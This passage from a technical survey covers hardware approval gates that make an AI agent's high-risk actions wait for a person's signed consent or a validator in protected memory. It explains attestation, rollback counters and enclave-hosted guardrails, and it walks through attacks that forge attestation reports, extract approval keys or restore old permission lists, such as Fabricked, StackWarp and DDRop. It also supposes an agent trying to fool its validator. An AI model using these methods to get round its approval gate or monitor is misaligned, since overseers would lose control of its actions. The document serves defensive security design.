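In March, Yubico (2026), which makes the YubiKey, announced a joint product with the access-management company Delinea that uses "Role Delegation Tokens" to link an agent's action to a person's approval. Yubico says a tap on the key signs the approval and binds it to the agent's "execution context", to guard against changes in the agent's environment or task after the person has agreed. SecurityBrief US's *Yubico & Delinea link AI actions to human approval* (2026) describes the aim as proving that a verified person approved a specific action. Yubico also has a partnership with OpenAI, for logging in to AI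 accounts.

Yubico also offers a design with IBM and the login company Auth0. IT Brief New Zealand reports that IBM's agents run the workflow, Auth0 sends the request to the approver, and the approver uses a YubiKey before the action goes ahead. In an example from Wordtext's *Securing agentic AI*, the request "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" reaches the approver through a separate channel. Gliddon (2026) reports in *Yubico, IBM and Auth0 partner on human-in-the-loop agentic AI security* that the companies intend the design only for high-risk actions, such as large payments and releases of production code. Yubico argues against requiring a person for every action.

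An ordinary security key has no screen, so the approver must read the request on another device. If that device is the agent's own machine, an attacker there can display one payment and have the key sign another. Showing the request on a phone that the agent cannot control is safer.

Security also depends on what the key signs. If it signs a digest of the payment, the payment system can check the approval itself. If the tap only proves who the approver is, a server has to link that proof to the payment, and an attacker who controls the server can link it to a different payment. Yubico's description of its tokens fits the stronger design, while the account of the IBM and Auth0 product reads more like the weaker one. Most of the evidence on both products comes from the makers' announcements and press coverage, not security tests.

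### What formal verification has shown

The chips in this section run tens of thousands of lines of code or more, which is too much to meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis. Researchers have come closer to meeting it on very small devices. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) presents VRASED, which adds verified attestation to the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller with about 64 KB of addressable memory.

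A remote party sends the device a random challenge. The device computes a MAC over the challenge and its own memory, and the remote party compares the result with the MAC that the correct software would produce. Malware that stole the MAC key could forge the answer, so VRASED adds hardware that monitors the processor's signals and allows only the attestation routine to read the key.

The proof is split into parts. A program checked every reachable state of each small hardware circuit against a precise rule, such as "only this routine can read the key". The MAC code came from a library with its own proof. A theorem prover then showed that the rules together imply that the whole system is secure. The work also exposed a flaw in SMART, an earlier design that relied on the processor turning off interrupts instantly. Malware could have obtained the key during the short delay before interrupts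 were off.

*CASU* (2022) uses VRASED as a kind of approval gate for software. The device computes a MAC over a proposed update and installs the update only if the MAC matches a token sent with the request.

Attestation can show that a device is compromised but cannot force the device to act, because malware can ignore every command. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) guarantees that a chosen piece of trusted code runs after a trigger, even if an attacker controls all the other software and the DMA controllers. The trigger can be a button press, a timer or a network message. Cider and Lazarus offered a similar guarantee for timers only.

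The main property is short enough to write out:

**G**(trigger → **F**(PC = start))

PC is the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. **G** means "at all times" and **F** means "at some later point". So whenever the trigger occurs, the processor eventually reaches the first instruction of the trusted code.

GAROTA's hardware resets the device if software other than the trusted code tries to change the program memory, alter the trigger's settings or turn off interrupts. It also resets the device if anything interrupts the trusted code. After every reset, the trusted code runs before any other application, with interrupts and DMA off, so malware can't keep interrupting it.

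In an approval gate, the trusted code could clear the latch when someone presses a stop button. The hardware additions increased the processor's registers by 4.8% and its logic by 2.3%, with no noticeable loss of speed, and a desktop computer verified the hardware in 3.1 seconds. *ACFA* (2023) builds on this kind of guarantee to audit and repair compromised devices.

The proofs depend on several assumptions:

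- The processor behaves as its specification says.
- In VRASED, the compiler translates the verified code correctly.
- In GAROTA, someone has set up the trigger correctly and the trusted code has no bugs.
- Nobody attacks the hardware physically, and in GAROTA's network version, nobody blocks the messages.

GAROTA's property also sets no deadline. A software update only has to happen eventually, but a stop button has to work before the 2 GB file finishes transferring, so the button's designer must separately calculate the longest possible delay.

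### How secure chips fail

An attacker at the application level can only send messages to the chip, so the main danger is a flaw in the firmware that reads them. Under Caliptra's threat model, the fixed hardware must protect the most valuable secrets even if the attacker controls all the changeable code, including Caliptra's own firmware.

The other known failures need control of the host or physical access.

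| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting a discrete TPM through a misconfigured pin | Control of the kernel | None | Firmware that locks the pin's settings |
| Listening on a discrete TPM's bus | Minutes with the computer open | Under $10 | Encrypted messages to the TPM, plus a PIN |
| Voltage faults on AMD's firmware TPM | 2–3 hours with the computer | About $200 | Different hardware; a strong passphrase limits the damage |
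| EUCLEAK, a side channel in security keys | Minutes with the key, after opening it | About €11,000 | A newer key |

**Misconfigured pins.** On some PCs, the pin that resets the TPM can also work as a general-purpose output. If the firmware leaves the pin's settings unlocked, an attacker with kernel access can reset the TPM while the rest of the computer keeps running. The extend-only registers return to zero, and the attacker can fill them with the entries a normal start-up would produce. The TPM will then sign a report that trusted software is running, or release a key it should have withheld. The attacker could erase a record of used approvals in the same way, but the counters would keep their values and reveal that entries were missing.

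A discrete TPM communicates with the processor over wires on the motherboard, and an attacker can read any unencrypted traffic there. If the TPM stores a shared MAC key and sends it to the processor unencrypted at start-up, the attacker can copy the key. The risk is much smaller if the TPM keeps the validator's private key and sends out only signed approvals.

**Voltage faults.** A firmware TPM has no exposed bus, but its security depends on the processor that runs it. Jacob and colleagues briefly disturbed the supply voltage of AMD's security processor and extracted a secret unique to that chip. From this they derived the keys that protect the TPM's stored data, which let them read all of it. They could also test passphrase guesses on another machine, where the TPM's limits on guessing didn't apply. An attacker who did this to a validator could sign approvals on any machine, and could presumably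 restore old counter values too.

A firmware update cannot replace a secret built into the chip. Some newer designs try to detect tampering with the chip's voltage or clock. Apple's Secure Enclave, for example, monitors both and stops until the next reset if either leaves the safe range.

**EUCLEAK**, an attack published in 2024, exploits a timing flaw in some Infineon security chips, including those in YubiKey 5 models with firmware older than version 5.7. The time these chips took for one step of signing varied slightly with a secret number, so an attacker could work out the private key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals. Infineon's code had passed about 80 security certifications over 14 years without anyone noticing the flaw.

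Someone who borrowed an approver's key for long enough could make a copy that signs without a tap. Owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so a company that uses affected keys for approvals should replace them and remove the old public keys from every enforcement point.

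## Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

A validator that reads whole files, such as another AI model, needs more memory and speed than a secure microcontroller offers. Server processors from Intel, AMD and Arm can run it on their main cores instead, in memory that the operating system and hypervisor should be unable to read or change. The host still controls when the validator runs, supplies its memory and carries its messages, so it can always stop the validator. Stopping it does not bypass an approval gate, because the network card sends nothing without an approval.

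### Who owns each page

If the validator keeps its list of permitted servers in one 4 KB page, the host could map a different page, with a longer list, to the same address without changing the original. All four designs let the host keep managing memory, but each adds a check that the host cannot edit.

Intel SGX, released in 2015, protects one part of a program, called the enclave. The rest of the program can enter the enclave only at fixed points. Wilke (2025) explains in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* that the operating system still writes the page tables, but the processor keeps a second table in protected memory. This table records which enclave owns each page, the virtual address where the page belongs and what the enclave may do with it. If the operating system maps the wrong page to an enclave address, the mapping doesn't match the second table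 and the processor blocks the access. An enclave cannot contain a kernel, so developers at first had to rewrite their software to use SGX.

The other three designs protect a whole virtual machine (VM), including its kernel, so a company can move an existing validator into a protected VM with few changes.

AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table with a 16-byte entry for every page of memory in the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how a VM gets a page in two steps. The hypervisor first assigns the page to the VM at a particular address, which always marks the page as "not yet accepted". The VM then accepts it with an instruction that the hypervisor cannot run on its behalf. If the hypervisor later swaps the page that holds the server list, the new page is unaccepted, and the processor raises an exception inside the validator's VM. The VM should then shut down, because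 if it accepted the same address a second time, the hypervisor could switch between the two lists at any time.

Intel TDX puts a small piece of trusted software, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the VM. The module runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter, and only the module can write the page tables for the VM's private memory. The hypervisor has to request each change, and the module never gives the same private page to two VMs.

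Arm CCA divides the check between hardware and firmware. The hardware compares every memory access with a table that assigns each page to one of four "worlds": normal, secure, realm or root. *CCX* (2026) notes that only the Monitor, firmware in the root world, can write this table. The hypervisor runs in the normal world and confidential VMs run in the realm world, so the table keeps the hypervisor out of the VMs' memory. The validator and other customers' VMs are all in the realm world, so the table does not separate them from each other. A second piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, separates them by using different page tables for each VM. According to *Sharing is caring* (2026), it also overwrites a page with zeros before the host gets it back.

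These checks also keep out ordinary devices. The network card cannot read the validator's private memory, so the two exchange messages through shared pages that the host can also write to. The validator must therefore copy each request into private memory before checking it, as the card does with the file.

### Encryption without freshness

All four designs encrypt protected memory as it leaves the processor, but only the oldest version can detect by cryptography alone that someone has replaced the data with an old copy.

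| Design | Encryption | Cryptographic check for altered data | Cryptographic check for old copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | AES with a new nonce for every write | Yes | Yes |
| SGX on servers since 2021 | 128-bit AES-XTS | No | No |
| TDX | 128-bit AES-XTS | Optional 28-bit MAC | No |
| SEV-SNP | 128-bit AES-XEX or 256-bit AES-XTS | No | No |
| CCA | A block cipher with a separate context for each VM | No | No |

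XEX and XTS mix the memory address into the encryption, so a block copied to a different address decrypts to nonsense. But the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted block. If the validator removes a server from its list at noon, an attacker who can write back the encrypted page from 11:59 puts the server on the list again, and the page decrypts without an error.

The original SGX prevented this with a tree of authentication codes. Every write used a fresh nonce, the tree covered all the nonces, and the processor kept the root of the tree on the chip. An old page would need its old nonce, which no longer matched the root. However, the processor had to check a path through the tree at each memory access, and the path grew longer as the protected memory grew. The codes and the tree took up about a quarter of that memory, and Intel limited the total to 256 MB, shared by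 all enclaves on the machine.

An AI model can easily need hundreds of times as much memory as the original SGX could protect. Server SGX now supports up to 512 GB per processor socket. At that size, the old scheme would use about 128 GB for its own records. Intel reached 512 GB by giving up freshness, the guarantee that reading from memory returns the latest data written there.

Access rules now provide most of the protection that cryptography used to provide. SEV-SNP blocks the hypervisor from writing to a VM's private pages. On TDX, a write by the host causes a fatal error the next time the VM uses that memory. TDX's optional MAC adds some protection, since a random change has a one in 268 million chance of passing and a failed check permanently disables the location. But the memory module stores the MAC beside the data, so an attacker can pass the check by restoring old copies of both.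 The access rules constrain only software, so an attacker with an interposer on the memory bus can bypass them.

SEV-SNP also let the hypervisor read the encrypted pages, which can reveal when a value changes or repeats. Newer AMD processors can hide these pages from the hypervisor, and a VM's owner can require this protection before the VM starts.

### Proving which code is running

The network card needs proof that it is communicating with the approved validator inside a protected VM, not with a copy that the host has edited. Attestation provides this proof in much the same way on all four designs. The details here are for SEV-SNP.

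When the host creates the VM, AMD's secure processor, a separate core on the same chip, loads the first pages one at a time. After each page it updates a running digest, which in slightly simplified form is:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ SHA-384(page) ‖ address ‖ page type ‖ permissions)

Changing one byte, or the order of the pages, changes the final digest. The digest typically covers the VM's firmware, its kernel, the first set of files in memory, the kernel's start-up options and the initial state of the processor, but nothing the VM loads later. If the validator reads its rules from a disk after starting, an attacker can change the rules without changing the digest. The company should therefore put the rules in the initial image, or put their hash there and have the validator check the rules against it.

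Once the VM is running, the validator can request a report of about 1 KB. The report contains the digest, the firmware versions, the security settings and 64 bytes that the validator chooses. The secure processor signs it with a key derived from the firmware versions and secrets in the chip's fuses, so a firmware update changes the chip's key. AMD's root key signs a certificate for the processor family's key, which signs a certificate for each chip's key.

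The verifier, here the network card, makes these checks:

1. The root certificate matches a copy already on the card, each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above it, and AMD has not revoked any of them.
2. The chip's key produced the signature on the report.
3. The digest is on the company's list of approved validators.
4. Debugging is off, the firmware is recent enough, and the other security settings are acceptable.
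5. The request came from the privilege level at which the validator runs.
6. The 64 chosen bytes match what the card expects.

Without the last check, the host could present a genuine report from last month. The third check requires the company to compute the digest in advance, so repeated builds of its software must be identical byte for byte. Even a timestamp inside a program changes the digest.

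The procedure is secure only if the chip's secrets stay secret. Asad and colleagues note that researchers extracted the secret behind these keys from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which is enough to forge reports. Even a genuine report describes only the start of the VM, so the digest stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug to break into the validator an hour later.

### From start-up to one approved transfer

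The card releases the approval key *k* only after attestation succeeds. The host can delay or drop everything marked "yes" in the sequence below.

| Step | What happens | Host carries it? | If the host alters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host loads the validator's image, and the secure processor measures it | Yes | The digest is wrong, and the card refuses at step 6 |
| 2 | The card sends a random number *r* | Yes | The report does not match *r* |
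| 3 | The validator generates a key pair and requests a report containing H(*r* ‖ public key) | Yes, encrypted | The secure processor rejects the request |
| 4 | The secure processor returns the signed report | Yes, encrypted | The validator rejects the reply |
| 5 | The validator sends the report, certificates and public key to the card | Yes | A signature or hash fails |
| 6 | The card makes its six checks and generates *k* | No | |
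| 7 | The card encrypts *k* with the validator's public key and sends it | Yes | The validator ends up with no key, or with one that the card does not accept |
| 8 | The agent submits the 2 GB file and the server's address, and the card supplies a nonce | Yes | The approval will not fit the real transfer |
| 9 | The validator copies the request into private memory, reads the file, applies its rules and computes the tag | No | |
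| 10 | The validator sends the 92-byte approval | Yes | The tag fails |
| 11 | The card copies the file from the host's memory, checks the digest and sends the file to the server | Yes, as far as the card | The digest fails |

The public key in step 5 is not secret, so the host could use it to encrypt its own key at step 7. The validator would then compute tags with that key, and the card would reject them all.

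If the company uses signatures instead of MACs, the validator can generate its key pair inside the VM and put a hash of the public key in the report, so no secret has to be transmitted.

A delay at any step prevents or postpones the transfer. If the host holds back the approval, or pauses the validator between steps 9 and 10, the card's nonce expires after 30 seconds. Losing a message that revokes a permission is more dangerous. If the validator sends the card an instruction to stop accepting approvals under rule version 12, the host can drop it, and unused approvals stay valid until they expire. Short expiry times limit the damage. For the same reason, a permission to keep running should lapse unless the validator renews it, as Cider's tickets do.

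In *CVM-Store*, Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) measured about 188 milliseconds for end-to-end attestation on SEV-SNP. The validator needs to attest only when it starts. After that, each approval takes one MAC.

### An old copy of the validator's own state

When the VM restarts, *k* is lost and the card has to repeat the attestation. Other data must survive the restart. For example, if the company allows 10 GB of transfers a day and the validator has already approved four 2 GB files that day, it must keep a record of those 8 GB.

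Sealed storage lets the host keep such data without being able to read or edit it. The validator encrypts and authenticates its state with a key that only approved code can obtain, and the host stores the result on disk. In CVM-Store, the VM generates a new key pair at every start. The owner checks the attestation report, then uses that key pair to send the VM the disk key. A restarted validator therefore cannot read its old state until it passes attestation again.

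The host can still return the copy from 9 a.m., when the validator had approved nothing. That copy has a valid authentication tag, so the validator would allow another 10 GB. This rollback attack also works on an AI validator's model, since the host could restore old weights with a known backdoor.

The usual defence is a counter outside the host's control that can only go up. The validator puts a version number in its state and, for each approval, works in this order:

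1. Write the new state, version 43, to the disk.
2. Advance the trusted counter from 42 to 43.
3. Release the approval.

At the next start, the validator rejects any state older than the counter. If the power fails after version 43 is saved to disk but before the counter advances from 42, the validator can safely continue because it has not yet sent the approval. If the counter advanced first, a power cut could leave the counter at 43 and the newest saved state at 42. The validator could not distinguish this from an attack and would lock itself out.

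Confidential VMs have no built-in counter to prevent rollback. Sommer and colleagues report that SGX's counters took 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wore out within days of use. A counter in a secure chip also ties the software's state to one machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) points out that if a migration system cannot move the counter with the software, the counter cannot prevent rollback.

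The approval gate already has one suitable counter in the network card. The card can include the highest approval number it has accepted in the encrypted message that delivers *k*. If that number is 42 and the 9 a.m. state contains 38, the validator can detect that the state is old. This adds almost no overhead, but it misses changes that don't lead to an accepted approval, such as a new rule.

A separate counter service covers those changes too. Sommer and colleagues report that existing services take 1 to 76 milliseconds per update, which allows 13 to 1,000 approvals a second if the validator makes them one at a time. CVM-Store is faster because it groups many writes into an "epoch" and updates the counter once per epoch. The host can then roll back any writes that the last update did not cover. An approval gate can avoid that risk by holding each approval until its epoch is complete, which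 adds some delay.

The counter service must survive restarts. ROTE, an earlier system, keeps counters in a group of SGX enclaves, and Rollbaccine copies a VM's disk writes to replicas. With three replicas, an update is complete once two have stored it. A restarting validator reads the latest value from two replicas, since any two include at least one that stored the update. A restarted replica must copy the current state from the others before it responds to requests. If one attacker can restart all three replicas at once, all three may lose the value, so they should run on machines with different administrators.

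The service also has to handle cloned validators. If the host starts two from the same state, each may record the same 2 GB of the daily limit as unused. Both then try to advance the counter from 42 to 43, and the service must accept only one of the two updates.

### AI validators in protected memory

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent and an open-source guardrail inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines. Each response comes with a signed report that covers the guardrail program and a hash of the request and response. A user can check that the developer ran the guardrail, without seeing the developer's private prompts.

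The team tried changing the guardrail's code, the report and the response, and verification caught all 210 attempts. Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical server that can run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the enclave has to hold its whole software environment in memory. The price difference would be much smaller for a company that already runs its validator on a large server.

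The protection has large gaps. The guardrail's AI model, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service, so the report proves that the program called the model but not what the service did. Users also have to trust Amazon's hypervisor, while SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA are designed to remove the need to trust a hypervisor. Even a guardrail that runs correctly can miss unsafe content, and in the team's test Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of it. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

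Attestation can also cover a test of a model's performance. *Attestable Audits* (2025) loads a model, the test code and the test data into protected memory, runs the benchmark there and publishes the signed result in a public registry. The prototype tested Llama 3.1. A network card could, in principle, accept only validators whose model has a good enough result in such a registry, though a benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a validator would resist an agent trying to fool it.

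A company also has to decide whether the agent and the validator should share a VM. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that confidential VMs can't share protected memory under SEV-SNP because each has its own key. With two VMs, the agent would have to pass the 2 GB file through memory that the host can read, and encrypt it first if it is confidential.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that puts all the parts in one VM and uses SEV-SNP's four privilege levels to separate them. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the policy engine at the second, and the agents at the third. The table that records page ownership also stores permissions for each level, so an agent should not be able to write to the policy engine even if it takes over its own level completely. The engine checks every call to a tool or another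 agent. A rule can, for example, limit an agent to one purchase or require the user's consent before a bank transfer.

On a set of web tasks, each step took 7% longer on average with Omega than with ordinary VMs, and 36% longer than with containers, which are lighter but share a kernel. The team also used an automated tool to prove that Omega's attestation protocol is secure if the hardware works as specified. But the prototype did not yet use the privilege levels, so all the measurements exclude the barrier that matters most for an approval gate. The team estimates that switching levels would add at most 0.03%, based on a separate test in which one round trip took about 0.01 milliseconds. That speed estimate seems plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the complete system keeps an agent out.

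Attestation times vary widely, mostly because the systems measure different things. *EnclaveX* (2026) attests a TDX machine together with its graphics processor.

| System | What it attests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | One response, report generation only | 0.098 s |
| CVM-Store | A confidential VM | 0.188 s |
| *EnclaveX* | A confidential VM and a graphics processor | 1.18 s |
| Omega | The platform | 8.3 s |
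| Omega | The AI model | 15.6 s |
| Omega | One agent | 1.6 s |

Omega can reuse most of its results, so each new input and output takes about 0.2 seconds. That would still be too slow for a gate that approves thousands of database changes a second. Such a gate should attest the validator once and then rely on *k*.

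## Attacks on enclaves by the host and by people with physical access

A confidential VM protects the validator only as long as the processor's checks work. If they fail, an attacker who can read the validator's memory learns the key *k*, which is enough to compute valid tags. An attacker who can forge an attestation report can get the network card to send the key to the attacker's own VM. An attacker who can hold memory at an old value can keep a server on the permitted list after the company has removed it.

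From autumn 2025 to November 2026, researchers published at least eleven attacks with one or more of these effects. Seven need control of the host but no physical access, and the other four need someone to open the machine.

### Misrouting the secure processor's traffic

When the server starts, AMD's secure processor fills in the table that SEV-SNP uses to record who owns each page of memory. The processor's writes reach the memory chips over the Infinity Fabric, a network inside the chip that connects cores, memory and devices. The boot firmware sets some of its routing, although AMD's design assumes that the firmware may be hostile.

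The chip has separate routing rules for memory and for devices, and a lock stops the boot firmware from changing the memory rules. But Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that the device rules take priority when an address matches both, so altered device rules can divert writes meant for memory. The secure processor then starts up without an error but leaves part of the table blank. This lets the host forge a VM's attestation report or switch the VM into debug mode, in which the hypervisor may read and write its memory. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%.

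AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) traces the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to firmware that did not verify a lock.

BreakFAST requires control of only the hypervisor. Requests on the chip's network carry a privilege level from 0 (most privileged) to 7 (least privileged). The hypervisor's requests have level 7, while the secure processor's have level 0, even for routine jobs that don't need it. The hypervisor can ask the secure processor to do one of these jobs, such as moving a page, and rearrange addresses so that the result goes to a device inside the chip instead of to memory. This is a "confused deputy" attack, in which a privileged component uses its authority on behalf of a component that lacks it.

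With this method, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST*, switched off the IOMMU's protection of confidential VMs, which let devices read and change their memory by DMA. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds. According to XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), it always worked. (XCA, short for "interconnect corruption attack", is the researchers' name for this family of attacks and for their website.)

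AMD (2026) attributes both flaws behind BreakFAST, CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972, to "missing lock bit protection" (CWE-1233). The second flaw may also let an attacker run code on the secure processor.

*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that interferes with caching rather than routing. A core keeps its recent changes in a cache and writes them to memory later. Normally, a component that reads memory gets the newest copy, even if that copy is still in a cache. The attack uses a setting that makes the secure processor skip the caches. The secure processor then reads old values, and when a core later writes out its cached copy, it overwrites whatever the secure processor has stored.

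The pair used this to forge the page that holds a VM's debug setting and measurement. They then switched on debug mode in a VM that had passed attestation, ran their own code inside it and biased the Linux kernel's random number generator. A biased generator would weaken any key the validator creates in its VM.

AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that exploiting CVE-2025-54509 requires precise timing, but XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports success every time, without stepping through the VM's instructions one by one. The XCA researchers have the stronger case because they built a working attack.

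Mior, made public in November 2026, also targets the start-up writes, but it sends them to a graphics card under the attacker's control instead of discarding them as Fabricked did. The researchers believe that the secure processor checks its values by reading them back, and the card can return what it received. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains that start-up therefore passes its checks while critical protections remain unset, including the entry that protects the table itself. The October 2025 attack *RMPocalypse* had corrupted the same entry with a single write.

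The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior's debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. It also worked with the optional feature that hides encrypted pages from the hypervisor turned on. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which most AI servers already have.

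| Attack | Control needed | EPYC processors | Success | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series | 100% | Fixes for servers in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Tested on the 9334 and 9135; AMD also lists the 7003 and 8004 series | 100% | Fixes for servers in November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Tested on the 9124 and 9135; AMD lists the fourth and fifth generations | 100% | A security advisory |
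| Mior | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Tested on the 9135; the team suspects the third and fourth generations too | 1,000 of 1,000 | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

All four attacks are on AMD chips, but this is weak evidence that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel's chips but gave up because the checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. XCA says Staleus can't apply to Intel TDX or Arm CCA, whose security does not rest on a separate secure processor. It is an open question whether something like BreakFAST would work on them.

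A company can use attestation to keep unpatched machines away from its gate. For Fabricked and BreakFAST, AMD publishes the lowest firmware version that a report should show after the fix. Fabricked changes the VM's measurement but not the firmware version, and the key that signs the report depends on that version. So an unpatched machine probably can't pass as a patched one unless the attacker can also run code on the secure processor. The company should raise the minimum version on the network card as soon as its servers have the update.

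AMD gives Fabricked a severity score of only 5.9 out of 10, but that is not a good reason to delay fixing it. The scoring system lowers a flaw's score when the attacker needs administrator rights, and SEV-SNP exists to keep out attackers who have those rights.

### StackWarp and Skyfall

Some host attacks interfere with the processor core that runs the VM. Many cores can run two programs at once, a feature called simultaneous multithreading. In StackWarp, published in January 2026, the hypervisor runs on one half of a core and the confidential VM on the other. The hypervisor can change an undocumented setting to shift the VM's stack pointer, the register that marks where a program keeps its temporary data and return addresses. The program then uses the wrong data or continues at the wrong instruction.

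*StackWarp* demonstrates four complete attacks, one of which recovers a private signing key. A single faulty signature was enough to reveal a 2,048-bit RSA key, according to The Hacker News (2026). The reason is a common shortcut. Signing is faster if the program does the calculation separately for each of the key's two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and then combines the results. If an error affects only the half for *q*, the faulty signature *s* on the padded hash *m* is still correct with respect to *p*, and so

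gcd(*s*ᵉ − *m*, *N*) = *p*

Here *N* is the product of the two primes, *e* is the public exponent, and gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. Anyone who has *p* can compute the private key and sign any approval, even after the company has repaired the host.

A validator can block this leak by verifying every signature before releasing it, which is quick with RSA. This check would not stop another of the four attacks, which ran code in the VM's kernel, where an attacker could use the key directly.

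AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw, CVE-2025-29943, as low severity and lists the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series as affected. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), an announcement from the researchers' institute, CISPA, lists all five generations of AMD's Zen processors. The lists probably differ because the first two generations don't offer SEV-SNP. AMD first released updates for the server chips in mid-2025. A company that cannot install them can turn off multithreading, though this slows the processor somewhat.

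Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, lets the host read a VM's data but not change it. To save time, a processor's cache predicts where data is from a short hash of the address before checking the full address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an instruction may briefly receive someone else's data. AMD had already issued fixes for an earlier leak of this kind, but *SKYFALL* shows that the hashes also include physical addresses, which those fixes did not fully cover.

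In the Skyfall attack, a hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, which leaves part of the VM's saved state in the cache. The attack recovered register values from that state, including a disk-encryption key. The validator also passes *k* through registers each time it computes a tag, so Skyfall might expose *k* too.

The demonstration was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead interrupt an unmodified VM at the right point. AMD's processor update for the flaw, CVE-2026-40671, has the same August date as the Mior firmware, and AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware in November.

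### Interposers that listen and interposers that redirect

The physical attacks all use an interposer on the memory bus and exploit what designers gave up to protect large memories.

WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, work on DDR4 memory. WireTap only records memory traffic. This can reveal secrets because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same block. The researchers recovered enough to forge attestation reports that look like those of a genuine SGX enclave. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the setup at about $1,000.

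Battering RAM costs less than $50 and changes the address signals while the machine is running. This creates memory aliases after AMD's start-up check for them has finished. The attacker can then read and write an enclave's memory on SGX and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

In October 2025, Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* extended the listening attack to DDR5 memory. The paper presents it as an attack on the confidential computing features of Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. The researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025).

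For an approval gate, losing an attestation key is worse than losing *k*. The company can replace *k* quickly, but whoever steals an attestation key can sign a report for any software on any computer until the chip's maker revokes the key. The host delivers the list of revoked keys to the network card and can withhold it, so the card should stop accepting reports when its latest list is more than, say, a day old.

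### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that drops writes to memory. The attack uses a small board of switches and a controller, built from parts that cost $159 per set, not counting assembly or research. An attacker can install the board in minutes. DDRop works at full DDR5 speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice.

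DDR5 memory changed the way processors send addresses, which makes Battering RAM's method impractical. DDRop instead exploits the memory's error handling. A memory module checks each command for transmission errors, discards any faulty command and alerts the processor. The board causes an error in a write command and blocks the alert, so the module discards the write and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

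The memory cell keeps its previous contents, which still decrypt correctly. TDX's optional authentication code does not reveal the missing write either, because the authentication code stored with the old contents is also old and still matches them.

On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used missing writes to gain control of the machine's entire memory. When the TDX module sets up a new page table for a VM, it first fills the table with empty entries. If those writes disappear, the table keeps the earlier contents of that memory, which the attacker has prepared. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address in the machine. The team reports that this step works every time.

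They demonstrated two uses of it. In the first, they corrupted the settings of a victim's VM. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the VM's debug bit, so five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The host could then copy the VM's memory in readable form and restore the original settings, and the victim would see no sign of the attack. If the victim were the validator, the copy would include *k*.

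In the second, the attackers started their own backdoored VM and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The TDX module then issued a valid report that identified the VM as the legitimate program. A network card would accept this report and send *k* to the attackers.

TDX's optional authentication code prevents attacks on a victim's memory but not forged reports. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the memory attacks worked only in the default mode, without the code. Turning on the code is worthwhile for a company worried about confidential files, but it does little for an approval gate, since the attacker can still obtain *k* with a forged report.

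DDRop can also make protected VMs on SEV-SNP continue with old data, which could bring back an approval that had been withdrawn. This is an inference, because the researchers did not test an approval gate.

Suppose the company instructs the validator at noon to remove a server from the permitted list. The validator writes the shorter list, but the interposer discards the write. For a while the validator still reads the correct list from the processor's cache, so an employee who tested the change at 12:01 would find that it worked. When the processor reuses that cache space, it drops its copy, and the next read returns the old list from the memory chip, with the server still on it.

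The validator would then issue new approvals for the removed server. Each would have a fresh nonce, a valid tag and the next counter value, so the network card would accept it. The same attack could work on the record of how much data the agent has sent that day.

An approval that the card has already used is safe, because its counter is on the card and not in the server's memory. The attack on the list is also difficult in practice, because the traffic is encrypted and the attacker has to work out which of many millions of writes carries the change. Controlling the host would help, since the host delivers the instruction to the validator and the attacker could see from there roughly when the validator acts on it.

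*CacheWarp*, an earlier attack on SEV-SNP, produced a similar effect in software, without an interposer. It let the hypervisor discard changes that were still in the cache, which returned a VM's memory to its previous state.

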